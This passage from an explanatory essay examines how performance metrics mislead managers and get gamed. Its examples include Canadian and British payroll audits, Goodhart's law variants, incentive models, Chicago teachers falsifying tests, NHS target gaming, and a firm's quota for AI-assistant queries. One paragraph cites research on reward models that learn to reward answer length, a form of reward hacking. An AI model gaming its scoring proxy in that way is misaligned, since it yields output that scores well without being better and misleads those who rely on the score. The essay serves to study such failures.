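Auditors in both countries found measures that made a service look faster than it was. Canada's pay centre counts only the time its advisers spend on a case when it reports how long a change in pay takes to process. It leaves out time spent checking their work and waiting for another department to send or correct a form. Suppose an adviser spends three days on a promotion, waits 40 days for a document and then needs two more days for checks. The pay centre would report three days, although the employee waited 45. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada warned that this can hide the bottlenecks managers need to find.

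One of the British contractors, arvato, had a similar performance indicator for departments' frequent requests to change the software. It measured how long arvato took to send a first response, not how long it took to make the change. The National Audit Office reported that another indicator, for prompt payment of bills, included payments that arvato's centre had not processed.

The two governments may not have meant to deceive anyone. It seems unfair to mark an adviser down because someone in another department delayed a form, so it makes sense to stop the clock while she waits. But when managers use the same number to judge the whole organisation's service, it can mislead them because it leaves out the delay.

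### Why audited failures are a poor sample

Canada's Auditor General chooses audit topics for their "significance", and a payroll system that fails to pay people is more significant than one that works. If 10 of 100 reorganisations went badly, and auditors examined 8 of those and 4 of the others, two-thirds of the audited projects would be failures, compared with a tenth of all projects.

This is less of a problem for the British reports, because they follow one government programme through good and bad periods, and the five centres in the 2012 report served half of all central government employees. Auditors also publish favourable findings. The 2026 Canadian audit concluded that, overall, the government was managing the replacement of Phoenix well enough for the new system to deliver accurate pay and value for money.

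Selection also makes it harder to learn what caused the failures. After a disaster, auditors look for misleading dashboards and ignored warnings, and they usually find some, but projects that went well may have had them too. These audits don't examine the dashboards of successful projects as closely, so they can't show whether misleading dashboards make failure more likely.

These cases are even weaker evidence about private firms. The National Audit Office wrote in 2012 that private companies typically save more than 20 per cent by sharing such services and recover their investment in under five years. Its source was a 2007 study of finance departments by the Hackett Group, a consultancy, so the claim is thin evidence about HR, which most of the British centres found harder to standardise than finance. A round figure like 20 per cent can also help a management fashion spread, whether or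 not the figure is right. The cases therefore support premise 1, that reorganising HR led to worse decisions, for Phoenix and perhaps for some of the early British centres, but they don't show what happened when private firms reorganised HR.

### What to look for elsewhere

Managers should first check whether anyone has yet achieved the performance that a saving depends on. Canada's forecast required each adviser to handle 400 files. The auditors said that the department should have tested the first step, 200 files, on the old system before it committed to the rest.

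It also matters whether an organisation cuts staff before the new system has been shown to work. In January 2016 the department told senior officials from across the government that a delay would leave it without enough money or pay advisers to keep the old system running. By then, even someone who no longer believed the forecast would have found it hard to abandon.

A summary score is more dangerous when nobody can trace it to the underlying records, or when the people being scored control its inputs. Penalties can add to the danger. Under the British contracts of the 2010s, both departments and contractors had reason not to admit that they would miss a deadline, because whoever admitted it first might have to pay for the delay.

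Finally, someone must have the authority and a reason to act on bad news. While the British government was building a central recruitment system for the civil service, the project's managers repeatedly recorded the risk that the shared service centres would not adopt it. From 2023, some centres said they would rather use their own software. The Cabinet Office did not scale the project back until October 2025, at an estimated cost of £26 million to £38 million.

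## Why does a measure get worse when managers act on it?

Canada's pay centre excludes the time it spends waiting for other departments from its processing times, so those figures would mislead managers even if nobody tried to improve them. Other measures start out informative and lose their value once managers use them to choose or reward people. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. A manager can select based on random variation in a measure, push the measure to extreme values, mistake what causes it, or give people a reason to game it.

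### Noise, extremes, mistaken causes and gaming

A salesperson's quarterly figures depend partly on skill and partly on luck, such as whether a big customer happened to need something. The top salesperson probably had plenty of both, and will probably sell less next quarter. Manheim and Garrabrant model a metric as the goal plus random noise, and point out that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is fairly harmless, though, because the sales figures are as accurate as before, and the manager only has to lower their expectations of the top salesperson. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome.

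Extreme values do more damage because the measure stops working there. Skilled call-centre agents may finish a call in six minutes where others take nine, so a manager looking at ordinary calls will rightly see short ones as a good sign. But an agent who averages 90 seconds is probably hanging up on people. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons for such failures. The manager may have drawn too simple a rule from a narrow range of cases, or the conditions themselves may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Managers get little warning of either from ordinary data, because the trouble begins outside the range the data cover.

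A mistake about causes matters when a manager tries to raise a measure instead of just reading it. Suppose a firm's best analysts use AI the most, because curious people try new tools and also do good work. AI use could then be a decent guide to whom to promote, as long as nobody tries to raise it. If the firm orders all its analysts to use AI more, AI use will go up, but the analysts won't become more curious and their work may be no better.

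Acting on a measure can break its link to the goal even when the manager understands that link perfectly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, someone uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind.

AI scoring systems can learn to treat a correlation in their training data as a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example of this in reward models, which are AI models that score text in place of a better judge of quality. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to reward length. Anyone who then picks the highest-scoring answers will get longer answers that are no better.

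Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe a study in which researchers searched patients' records for signs of a future stroke. Some of the best predictors were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. The records showed only diagnosed strokes, and people who see doctors often are more likely to be diagnosed. A system that learns from old performance reviews could similarly learn to recognise employees whose work managers notice.

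Gaming involves other people with their own aims. Sometimes they exploit a measure that managers would have used anyway, and sometimes the reward itself creates the behaviour. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second case a cobra effect, after a story, which they doubt is true, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A support team that earns a bonus for every ticket it closes can do much the same by splitting one customer's problem into three tickets.

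### Promoting the top tenth by score

Whether gaming leads to worse decisions depends on how good the score was before and how well the manager would have chosen without it. Suppose a firm wants to promote the 10 per cent of its staff who will contribute most, and that contributions, scores and managers' judgements all follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If contributions are measured in standard deviations from the average, the average employee is at 0 and about one in six is above 1.

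The top 10 per cent of a bell curve average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. If the firm could see contribution directly, the people it promoted would average that much above the mean in contribution. It can see only a score, so their expected contribution is 1.755 times the correlation between score and contribution. That correlation is 1 for a perfect score and 0 for a useless one.

| Basis for promotion | Correlation with contribution | Expected contribution of those promoted |
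|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0 | 0 |
| Gamed score | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Manager's judgement | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Ungamed score | 0.6 | 1.05 |

If one standard deviation of contribution is worth £10,000 a year, the firm gains about £1,800 a year per promotion when it replaces the manager's judgement with the ungamed score. If gaming then lowers the correlation to 0.4, the firm ends up about £1,800 worse off than with judgement alone, though still far better off than if it promoted people at random.

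Only a lot of gaming would cancel the score's advantage over the manager's judgement. If a score is contribution, with a variance of 1, plus an unrelated error, its correlation with contribution is 1 divided by the square root of (1 + the variance of the error). The score's correlation of 0.6 implies an error variance of 1.78, and the manager's correlation of 0.5 implies 3. Gaming would therefore have to add a variance of 1.22 to bring the score down to the level of the manager's judgement. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 1.1, so employees would have to differ slightly more in how much they game than in how much they contribute. If everyone inflated their score by the same amount, the ranking would not change.

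This result assumes that gaming is unrelated to contribution, and even a modest correlation between them changes it substantially. If weaker employees game more, with a correlation of −0.3, a gaming variance of only 0.32 eliminates the advantage. If stronger employees game more, with a correlation of +0.3, the variance must reach 11.4 to eliminate it. A firm worried about gaming therefore needs to know which employees game the measure as well as how much gaming there is.

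Employees can also game a promotion threshold by taking more risk. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) studies workers who can make their results more variable without changing the average. Suppose an employee expects a score one standard deviation below the promotion line, which gives her a 16 per cent chance of reaching it. Riskier projects that double the spread of her score raise that chance to 31 per cent, though she contributes no more on average. The paper shows that if workers are indifferent to risk and the firm can't make them pay for bad results, the firm does best to pay a constant rate for output, with no jumps in pay.

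The firm can also combine the score with the manager's judgement. If the errors in the two are unrelated and the firm weights each by its reliability, the expected contribution of those promoted is 1.03 even with a gamed score, compared with 0.88 for judgement alone. A manager who hasn't noticed the gaming, and weights the score as if it were clean, still gets 0.94. The real benefit may be smaller, because employees who are good at impressing their boss may also be good at gaming the score. Still, in this example gaming does much more harm if the score replaces the manager's judgement than if it supplements it.

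### Paying people for the wrong work

Promoting people by score affects who gets a job, but paying them by score also affects how they work. A metric's *distortion* is the gap between the actions it rewards and the actions that create value. Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) describes a research project on one likely case. Customers can rate only what they notice right away, so the researchers ask whether surveys lead employees to put visible friendliness ahead of technical quality. For example, a garage that pays mechanics for good ratings might get friendlier service without better repairs.

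A small example shows what distortion does to the best level of pay. It follows the approach of Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's work in 1991 and of the economist George Baker's papers of 1992 and 2002. A technical support agent can spend effort on three activities:

- Solving callers' problems, which is worth 1 to the firm per unit of effort and earns 1 point from the scoring software.
- Writing up faults so that engineers can fix them, which is also worth 1 but earns no points.
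- Filling her calls with cheerful phrases, which is worth nothing but earns 1 point.

Each activity costs the agent half the square of the effort she puts into it, so each extra unit is harder than the last. If the firm pays her *b* per point, she increases her effort on each scored activity until the next unit would cost her as much as it earns. She therefore puts *b* units into solving problems, *b* into cheerful phrases and none into write-ups. The firm gets work worth *b*. Her effort costs ½*b*² on each of two activities, or *b*² in total, which leaves a surplus of *b* − *b*² for the firm and the agent to share.

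This surplus is greatest when *b* is 0.5, at 0.25. When *b* is 1, the work is worth 1 and the effort costs 1, so the surplus is zero. If the bonus is higher than 1, the two of them are worse off than with no bonus at all. A bonus of 1 might look right to the firm, since that is what a unit of problem-solving is worth. The firm would also see scores twice as high as with a bonus of 0.5, and might take this as proof that the scheme was working.

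So the firm does best by keeping the distorted score and halving the bonus. Even then it gets only a quarter of the possible surplus. If it could pay for exactly what it values, the agent would put one unit into solving problems and one into write-ups, for a surplus of 1.

Baker's later paper expresses distortion as an angle. If we draw the values of the three activities as one arrow, (1, 1, 0), and their weights in the score as another, (1, 0, 1), the angle between them is 60 degrees. The cosine of that angle is 0.5, and its square is the quarter that the firm can achieve. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, uses the cosine to define how much information a proxy contains. People who care only about the proxy still do some good if the cosine is above zero, but they do harm if it is below zero.

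Braganza also shows how gaming can spread without anyone deciding to do more of it. In his simulation, competitors who do badly on the proxy drop out and are replaced by copies of the winners, with small variations. Practices that improve the proxy but harm the goal become more common, until gaming settles at a level that depends on how informative the proxy is and how much people care about the goal for its own sake. A firm that closes its lowest-scoring teams and tells the rest to copy the highest-scoring ones is doing something similar, though we can't infer from the simulation how quickly a real firm would drift.

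Improving the metric can help more than adjusting the pay. If the support agent's software ignored cheerful phrases, the firm could pay the full 1 per point and get a surplus of 0.5. If the firm instead kept the flawed score at a bonus of 0.5, but also measured write-ups and paid 1 per unit for them, the surplus would be 0.75.

Thomas and Uminsky recommend the second approach, which uses several metrics alongside written or spoken accounts of the work. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring, quality of work and client service. They also advise against combining several metrics into one score, which AI-generated performance ratings often do.

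### When the best bonus is none

The support agent would not have written up any faults even without a bonus, so the bonus could not draw her away from that work. But most employees do useful work that they aren't paid extra for. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, assume that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and divide it between tasks as the employer asks. A bonus for one task can then draw their attention away from the others. Their leading example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking, and writing and speaking skills.

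The size of the best bonus depends on how much the tasks compete. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, if an employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, the best bonus is the value of an extra unit of effort on the measured task minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If a unit of effort on either task is worth 1, and each extra unit on the measured task displaces 0.7 units of the other, the bonus should be 0.3. If the tasks help each other, as when drilling arithmetic makes it easier to teach problem-solving, the bonus should be more than 1. If employees dislike risk, errors in the measure are another reason to keep the bonus low.

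Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus for the part of a job that can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine a homeowner who hires a builder. She can check whether he finishes on time, but she can't measure his courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done without any care is worthless to her. He is equally willing to spend an hour on either speed or care. If she offers any bonus for finishing on time, however small, he will spend all his hours on speed, because care earns him nothing. She does better to pay a fixed price and ask him to do both. This holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

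This is an exception to the rule that distortion calls for weaker incentives, and it depends on strong assumptions. A small bonus won't make a builder abandon all care if he takes pride in his work or hopes that the homeowner will recommend him. An employer that pays a fixed wage can also still use the figures to spot problems, although employees will treat them as a target if they expect the figures to affect their next promotion.

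Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their model explained why firms use so few explicit incentives. At McDonald's and Burger King, franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest, while managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive on sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant loses some of its future value, but a salaried manager does not, so rewarding the manager for this month's sales is riskier. This difference in incentives fits the model but doesn't prove it, since people who buy a franchise may differ from those who take a salaried job.

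They also suggest dividing work so that one person does the easily measured tasks and someone else does the rest. The support centre could pay one agent a bonus for taking calls and another a salary for writing up faults. The bonus would then no longer draw effort away from the write-ups, but the agent on the phones would still have a reason to use cheerful phrases.

### When the highest scores are mostly error

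The promotion example assumes that errors follow a bell curve, so huge errors almost never happen. If these errors are also unrelated to contribution, a stricter cut-off always finds better people. Other errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large ones are uncommon but occur far more often than a bell curve allows. Wealth, for example, has a heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with heavy-tailed errors a manager who selects too strictly can do worse than one who selects less strictly.

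Suppose that every employee's true contribution lies between 0 and 1, and that a firm rewards only people who score above 10. To score that high, the best employee needs an error of more than 9 in their favour, and the worst needs one of more than 10. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so nearly everyone who passes the threshold will have a true contribution close to 1. If errors instead follow one typical heavy-tailed distribution, an error above 9 is only 1.3 times as likely as one above 10. If the firm then raises the threshold to 100, the ratio falls to 1.03, and the people who pass are hardly better than a random sample of employees.

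El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider several cases where errors are independent of the goal. When both follow a bell curve, the score very slowly becomes less informative among the top scorers, but the goal keeps improving as the cut-off rises. In the promotion example, the ungamed score's correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.29 within the top 10 per cent, so the score is better for drawing up a shortlist than for ranking the people on it. When errors have a somewhat heavier, exponential tail and the goal has an upper limit, the goal eventually stops improving. They call this a weak Goodhart's law because further selection is useless but harmless.

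In the strong version, errors are heavy-tailed and the goal is bounded, as in the example with the bar at 100. As the firm becomes more selective, the average contribution of the employees it selects rises, then falls back to the average for employees chosen at random. Over part of this range, the better employees among the top scorers tend to have the lower scores.

Heavy tails can also make a metric better. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the highest scores become almost perfectly informative if a few employees contribute vastly more than everyone else and the metric's errors are less extreme. Some sales or research jobs may meet these conditions.

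They offer a rough guide to how selective a firm can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. With a correlation of 0.99 between metric and goal, selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive. Selecting only the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The guide assumes small errors, so it doesn't apply to ordinary performance scores. At a correlation of 0.6, for example, it gives an impossible minimum of 133 per cent of staff.

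If a measure's errors are independent of the goal and the goal is bounded, selecting ever more strongly on the measure ends up no worse than choosing at random. If the size of the errors depends on the goal, the result can be much worse than random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user, and chose its settings using a measure that underestimated how easily the user becomes addicted. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The setting that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539.

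*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines such dependence between goal and error more closely. If both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, stricter selection keeps improving the goal even when the two are related, although the measure's correlation with the goal still fades among top scorers. The paper also constructs a case in which errors are heavy-tailed and the lowest performers tend to have the largest ones. In that case, stricter selection drives the goal down to its lowest possible value. An office equivalent would be a leaderboard of AI token use on which the employees who do the least real work are the most likely to leave an AI agent running unproductively all night.

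Neither paper uses workplace data, so it is still unclear how often performance metrics have errors like these. A rating from 1 to 5 can't have an error of 100, but a token count has no upper limit, and one faulty program could use more tokens in a night than a whole department uses in a week. Rewarding whoever tops a token leaderboard is therefore riskier than considering everyone rated 4 or higher for promotion.

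### Forgetting that the score is a proxy

To pay a smaller bonus for a distorted score, or to discount a high one, a manager has to remember that the score is only a proxy. *Surrogation* means forgetting this and treating the metric as the goal itself. For example, a manager who wants loyal customers might track loyalty with a satisfaction survey. She is surrogating if she starts making choices that raise the survey score and stops asking whether customers are coming back.

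Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, named surrogation and tested what makes it more likely. They started from a psychological theory that people who face a hard question, such as "Is our strategy working?", often answer an easier one, such as "Did the number go up?", without noticing. In two experiments, people in the role of managers surrogated most when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim, and less when it depended on several measures of the same aim. If real managers behave like this, paying them for one number makes gaming worthwhile and also makes them less likely to notice the harm it does.

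*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, by the same researchers, reports that managers who had helped select the strategy were less prone to surrogation. Scores supplied ready-made by a software company could therefore carry a greater risk of surrogation, since the managers who use them may have had no say in what the scores were meant to capture. None of these experiments used an AI-generated score, though, and managers who distrust the software might be less likely to confuse its output with what it is supposed to measure.

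*An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* reports an experiment that recorded people's brain activity while they read phrases about measures and about strategy. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to the phrases about measures than to those about strategy. This fits the idea that a number is easier to grasp than the aim behind it, but it doesn't show that anyone made a worse decision as a result.

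It can be hard to tell surrogation from gaming. The American bank Wells Fargo measured long-term customer relationships by cross-selling, the number of products it sold to each customer, and Thomas and Uminsky present the result as a case of metrics replacing strategy. But the employees who opened about 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent can hardly have believed that they were building relationships. They were gaming the target under intense pressure, and if anyone was surrogating, it was the managers who kept pushing for more sales. NC State's *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy* notes that the bank has since replaced the single metric with several customer-focused ones. That should help managers who had lost sight of the goal, but it will do less to stop gaming by employees who can't meet their targets honestly.

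## How do people game a performance target?

The Wells Fargo employees who opened unwanted accounts made up their results. People can also game a target with real results, by moving them into a better-paid period, picking easier cases or neglecting work that doesn't count towards the target. Researchers documented all of this long before AI produced performance metrics. People rarely admit to gaming, so most of these researchers looked for patterns in the figures that honest work would not produce.

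### Moving results into another period

Salespeople at large software companies usually earn a percentage of each sale, and the percentage rises as their total for the quarter or year grows. Suppose a salesperson earns 5 per cent on her first $500,000 of sales in a quarter and 10 per cent on anything above that. She earns $50,000 if she closes one $500,000 deal in each of two quarters, but $75,000 if she closes both in the same quarter. If she discounts the second deal by $50,000 to persuade the customer to sign early, she still earns $70,000. The company then loses $50,000 in revenue and pays $20,000 more in commission than if she had closed the deals in separate quarters.

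Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, looked for this behaviour at a leading software vendor. The data covered nearly 8,000 deals, worth about $350,000 each on average, that 412 salespeople closed over seven years. About three-quarters of sales closed on the last day of a quarter. Customers have learned to wait for end-of-quarter discounts, which could also explain this timing, so Larkin calculated what the salesperson would have earned on each deal if it had closed one quarter earlier or later. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in the quarters when closing paid them more, which cost the vendor 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue.

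This is only the cost of the underpricing, not the net effect of the commission scheme. Kwak (2014), who used to work in the industry, points out in *The Cost of Comp Plans* that rising commissions may make salespeople work hard enough to outweigh the loss. He also suspects that companies keep such schemes because experienced salespeople would treat any replacement as a pay cut.

Company accounts show similar timing. As Steenburgh summarises it, a 1998 study by the economist Paul Oyer found that firms in many industries tend to report more revenue in the last quarter of their fiscal year and less in the first. Fiscal years end in different months at different firms, so the Christmas season alone doesn't explain the pattern. But company totals can't show how many of the extra sales were moved forward from the next quarter and how many came from harder work.

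Harder work can produce bunching too. In *Kinks as Goals*, Kuhn and Yu (2021) studied small retail sales teams that earned a bonus and higher commission rates at set sales levels. Sales bunched heavily at the bonus level, but average sales were also higher on days when the team could realistically reach a bonus or a higher rate. A manager who saw only the bunching might have scrapped a scheme that was working.

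Other firms might do better without such thresholds. Stanford GSB (2011) describes how Harikesh Nair and Sanjog Misra modelled every sales agent at a large contact lens manufacturer. Agents with no hope of meeting their quota had a reason to save their effort for the next period. The model predicted that removing quotas would raise profit.

Managers also have quotas, which can affect their decisions about staff. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson, 2013) used records from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to meeting or missing their own quotas. These managers have a personal reason to keep a weak salesperson, who will probably make some sales before the deadline, while a vacant position will make none. Benson estimated that managers' interest in meeting their own quotas explained 13 to 15 per cent of the cases in which they kept poor performers or adjusted salespeople's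 quotas. The study is more relevant to the argument about AI metrics than most research on gaming, because the target changed managers' decisions about other people.

### Choosing easy cases and timing reports

In the 1980s and 1990s, American job-training centres could earn extra money by meeting performance standards under the Job Training Partnership Act. Most standards measured how trainees did afterwards, such as whether they had a job, rather than how much the training had helped.

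Suppose one applicant has an 80 per cent chance of finding work without training and 85 per cent with it, while another has a 20 per cent chance without and 50 per cent with. A training centre that wants to meet its performance standard will prefer the first, even though training would add six times as much to the second applicant's chances. Researchers call this *cream skimming*.

A randomised trial of the programme let researchers compare the centres' measured results with what training had added. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) found that the short-run measures were only weakly related to long-run benefits, and sometimes negatively. Centres did respond to the standards, but cream skimming made little difference to the programme's efficiency. If a measure barely predicts who will benefit, choosing people by it is not much worse than choosing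 at random, though it can still be unfair to the applicants whom centres turn away.

A centre can have many promising trainees without having picked them for their promise. In their 2011 book *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues treat cream skimming as an important feature of the programme. But they also found that differences in who took part depended on eligibility rules, people's own choices and whether they had heard of the programme.

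Centres could also choose when to report that a trainee had finished. Suppose a centre needs 60 per cent of the trainees it reports this year to have jobs, but only 55 out of 100 do. If it waits until next year to report ten of the jobless trainees, it reports 55 out of 90, or 61 per cent, and meets the standard even though no more trainees have found work.

Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, used data from the late 1980s to test whether strategic reporting was a harmless bookkeeping trick or took time and other resources away from useful work. They found that it harmed the programme's real goal.

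In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose a way to detect gaming that nobody can observe directly. They compare how closely a measure correlates with the goal before and after an organisation starts rewarding the measure. A weaker correlation afterwards suggests gaming, and their data from a public organisation fitted this prediction. But the test needs a separate measure of the goal, and an employer that had a good one might not have needed the proxy.

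### Falsifying results

Chicago's public schools gave pupils a standardised multiple-choice test every year. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) used pupils' answers to every question from 1993 to 2000, covering more than 700,000 yearly pupil records, to estimate how often teachers or administrators cheated.

They looked for two signs. One was a class whose scores jumped in one year and then rose very little, or fell, in the next. Pupils usually keep some of what a good teacher taught them, so this pattern suggests they had never learned the material. The other was a strange pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers from many pupils, or a class that got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

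Suspicious answers and suspicious scores can each occur by chance, and in most classrooms the two were only weakly related. But among the classrooms with the most suspicious answers, far more had suspicious scores than would be expected from this weak relationship. Jacob and Levitt used the excess to estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because their method detected simulated cheating less than 60 per cent of the time when they crudely altered six answers for half the pupils in a class.

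In 2002 the school system let them check their method by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the original test, under conditions that made cheating impossible. These are the average gains in reading since the previous year:

| Classrooms | Gain on original test | Gain on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
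| All Chicago classrooms | 14.3 | not retested as a group |

When retested, the suspected cheaters' pupils lost more than a typical year's progress. A manager who rewarded the largest gains on the original test would have favoured those teachers over the ones whose pupils had learned more.

Jacob and Levitt don't estimate how much the cheating harmed pupils or conclude that schools should abandon tests. They cite several earlier studies in which holding schools to account for test scores seemed to raise achievement, and say that proper safeguards could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at fairly low cost.

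### Neglecting what the target leaves out

From 2001 the English health service gave each of its trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and ambulances, a star rating based on about 50 kinds of target. A few key targets, many of them for waiting times, mattered most. The government published the ratings, and managers of poorly rated trusts risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006) assessed the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

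In Bevan and Hood's worst example, a large hospital had a target for how long new eye patients waited for an appointment, but none for follow-up appointments. It met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. According to the hospital's incident forms, 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think this is probably an underestimate. A separate set of records that covered all patients revealed the harm.

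Family doctors had a target to see patients within 48 hours, and in many areas patients could not book an appointment further ahead than that. Some hospitals kept patients outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of coming through the door, and those ambulances could not answer other calls. Hospitals also brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waiting times, according to surveys by the British Medical Association.

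Some trusts also falsified figures. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. If a service records its times honestly, the number of responses should fall gradually from one minute to the next. At some services, the number rose sharply at eight minutes and then dropped steeply. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit.

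Yet patients did wait less. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004, although more people were using the service. The National Audit Office found that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied. According to official figures, by March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares of patients who had waited that long were 10, 16 and 22 per cent.

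Patient surveys give a rough idea of how much of the emergency improvement was real. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients were in and out within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients said so. Some of the gap may reflect poor record-keeping or poor memories. But the patients' figure had risen from 69 per cent two years earlier. Hospitals had no control over the survey answers, so this rise is better evidence of progress than the hospitals' own figures.

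Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how far gaming and neglect had offset the gains. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's work, wrote that there was "no doubt" that the approach had cut waiting times. The two judgements are compatible, because Timmins was writing about waiting times and Bevan and Hood about the whole service. Working out the net effect would have meant weighing thousands of shorter waits against harms such as the loss of sight in 25 patients, and no one was collecting the figures systematically.

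### What makes gaming more likely

Sharp thresholds make a small change in results unusually valuable. *Competition and Anomalies Redux* (2026) describes a carmaker's 2017 contract with its American dealers, which based each month's goal on the dealer's sales in the same month a year earlier. One version paid $200 per car for sales between 100 and 106 per cent of the goal, and $500 per car between 106 and 120 per cent. If the rate applies to every car sold that month, a dealer with a goal of 100 cars gets $21,000 for selling 105 and $53,000 for selling 106. The extra $32,000 means that a dealer who is one car short could sell that car at a very large discount and still profit.

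Basing targets on past results also creates what Bevan and Hood call a ratchet effect. A dealer who sells 130 cars this March will have to match that next March, so the dealer may benefit from selling fewer now. Soviet factory managers learned to beat the plan only slightly.

Raising the stakes can also increase cheating. In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and soon afterwards it stopped promoting pupils in some grades who scored too low. Cheating rose substantially in low-achieving classrooms, but not in average or high-achieving ones, where the new rules posed little threat. It rose even though Chicago didn't dismiss or reassign the staff of any elementary school on probation during this period.

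People game a target more when the measured item is easy to produce. A teacher with pupils from two grades in one room needs two sets of correct answers to cheat, and Jacob and Levitt found that cheating was 65 per cent less likely in such classrooms. An ambulance service needs more crews or better-placed depots to arrive sooner, but it can change a recorded time without either. An employee can also easily meet a quota for AI queries by typing pointless questions.

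Falsifying results is safer when checks are weak. Chicago teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat than those who swapped classes. English NHS trusts supplied much of the data that determined their ratings, and nobody audited it systematically. Five of nine trusts that had improperly adjusted their waiting lists came to light only after outside pressure. Bevan and Hood suggest that the government may have preferred not to look, because it also wanted the figures to improve. They recommend regular audits, unannounced visits and some randomness in what inspectors measure.

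Better checking does less to prevent neglect. An auditor who checked the eye hospital's waiting times for new patients might have found them all correct. The auditor would have discovered the harm only by asking about follow-up patients, whom the target did not cover.

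## What happened when employers counted AI use?

Earlier researchers mostly had to infer gaming from odd patterns in results. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) could observe it directly, because the employer they studied set a quota for AI queries and recorded the full text and time of each one.

### A quota of 200 queries a month

The employer, which the paper calls MedTech Corp, is a Chinese medical-device company with about 9,000 workers. On 1 March 2025 it gave its non-production staff an AI assistant that could search technical documents, customer records and regulations. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. But only 14.8 per cent of employees tried it in the first month.

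On 31 March the chief executive's office told all non-production employees, about 5,000 people, to submit at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who missed the quota got a formal warning the first time. Repeated failure meant a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay.

By the end of April, 46 per cent of employees had used the assistant at least once, and by the end of June 59 per cent had. The company imposed the quota everywhere at once, so there is no comparison group to show how many people would have tried a month-old tool anyway, but the jump was sudden enough that the quota probably caused most of it. After three months of the quota, four in ten employees had still never used the assistant, despite the fines.

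Those who did use the assistant mostly met the quota and then stopped. Of the monthly totals above zero, 12 per cent were exactly 200 and 95 per cent were no higher than 220. If people had asked questions only when they needed answers, some would have asked 150 and others 300. They also left many of their queries until the end of the month, when each of the last few days accounted for 7 to 8 per cent of the month's total, compared with about 3 per cent for each working day in the first half.

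A late query can still be useful, so Gong and colleagues also examined what employees had typed. They counted a query as repeated only if it exactly matched one the same employee had already submitted that month. An AI model then used the wording and the employee's job to classify each query as clearly related to work, weakly related, or personal, such as one asking whether an air fryer would destroy the omega-3 in fish. The model had no information about the employee's quota.

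To check the model, three people independently labelled 1,000 randomly chosen queries. The model's agreement with their majority label was 0.815 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A second method, which compared the wording of queries with descriptions of the company and the employee's role, gave similar results.

By this classification, 31 per cent of queries under the 200 quota were repeats or had nothing to do with work. Some of these were probably not written to fill the quota, since people repeat questions in the hope of a better answer. But the method misses anyone who changed a word before repeating a query, or who asked a sensible question about medical devices and never read the reply. The share of queries written only to fill the quota could well be higher.

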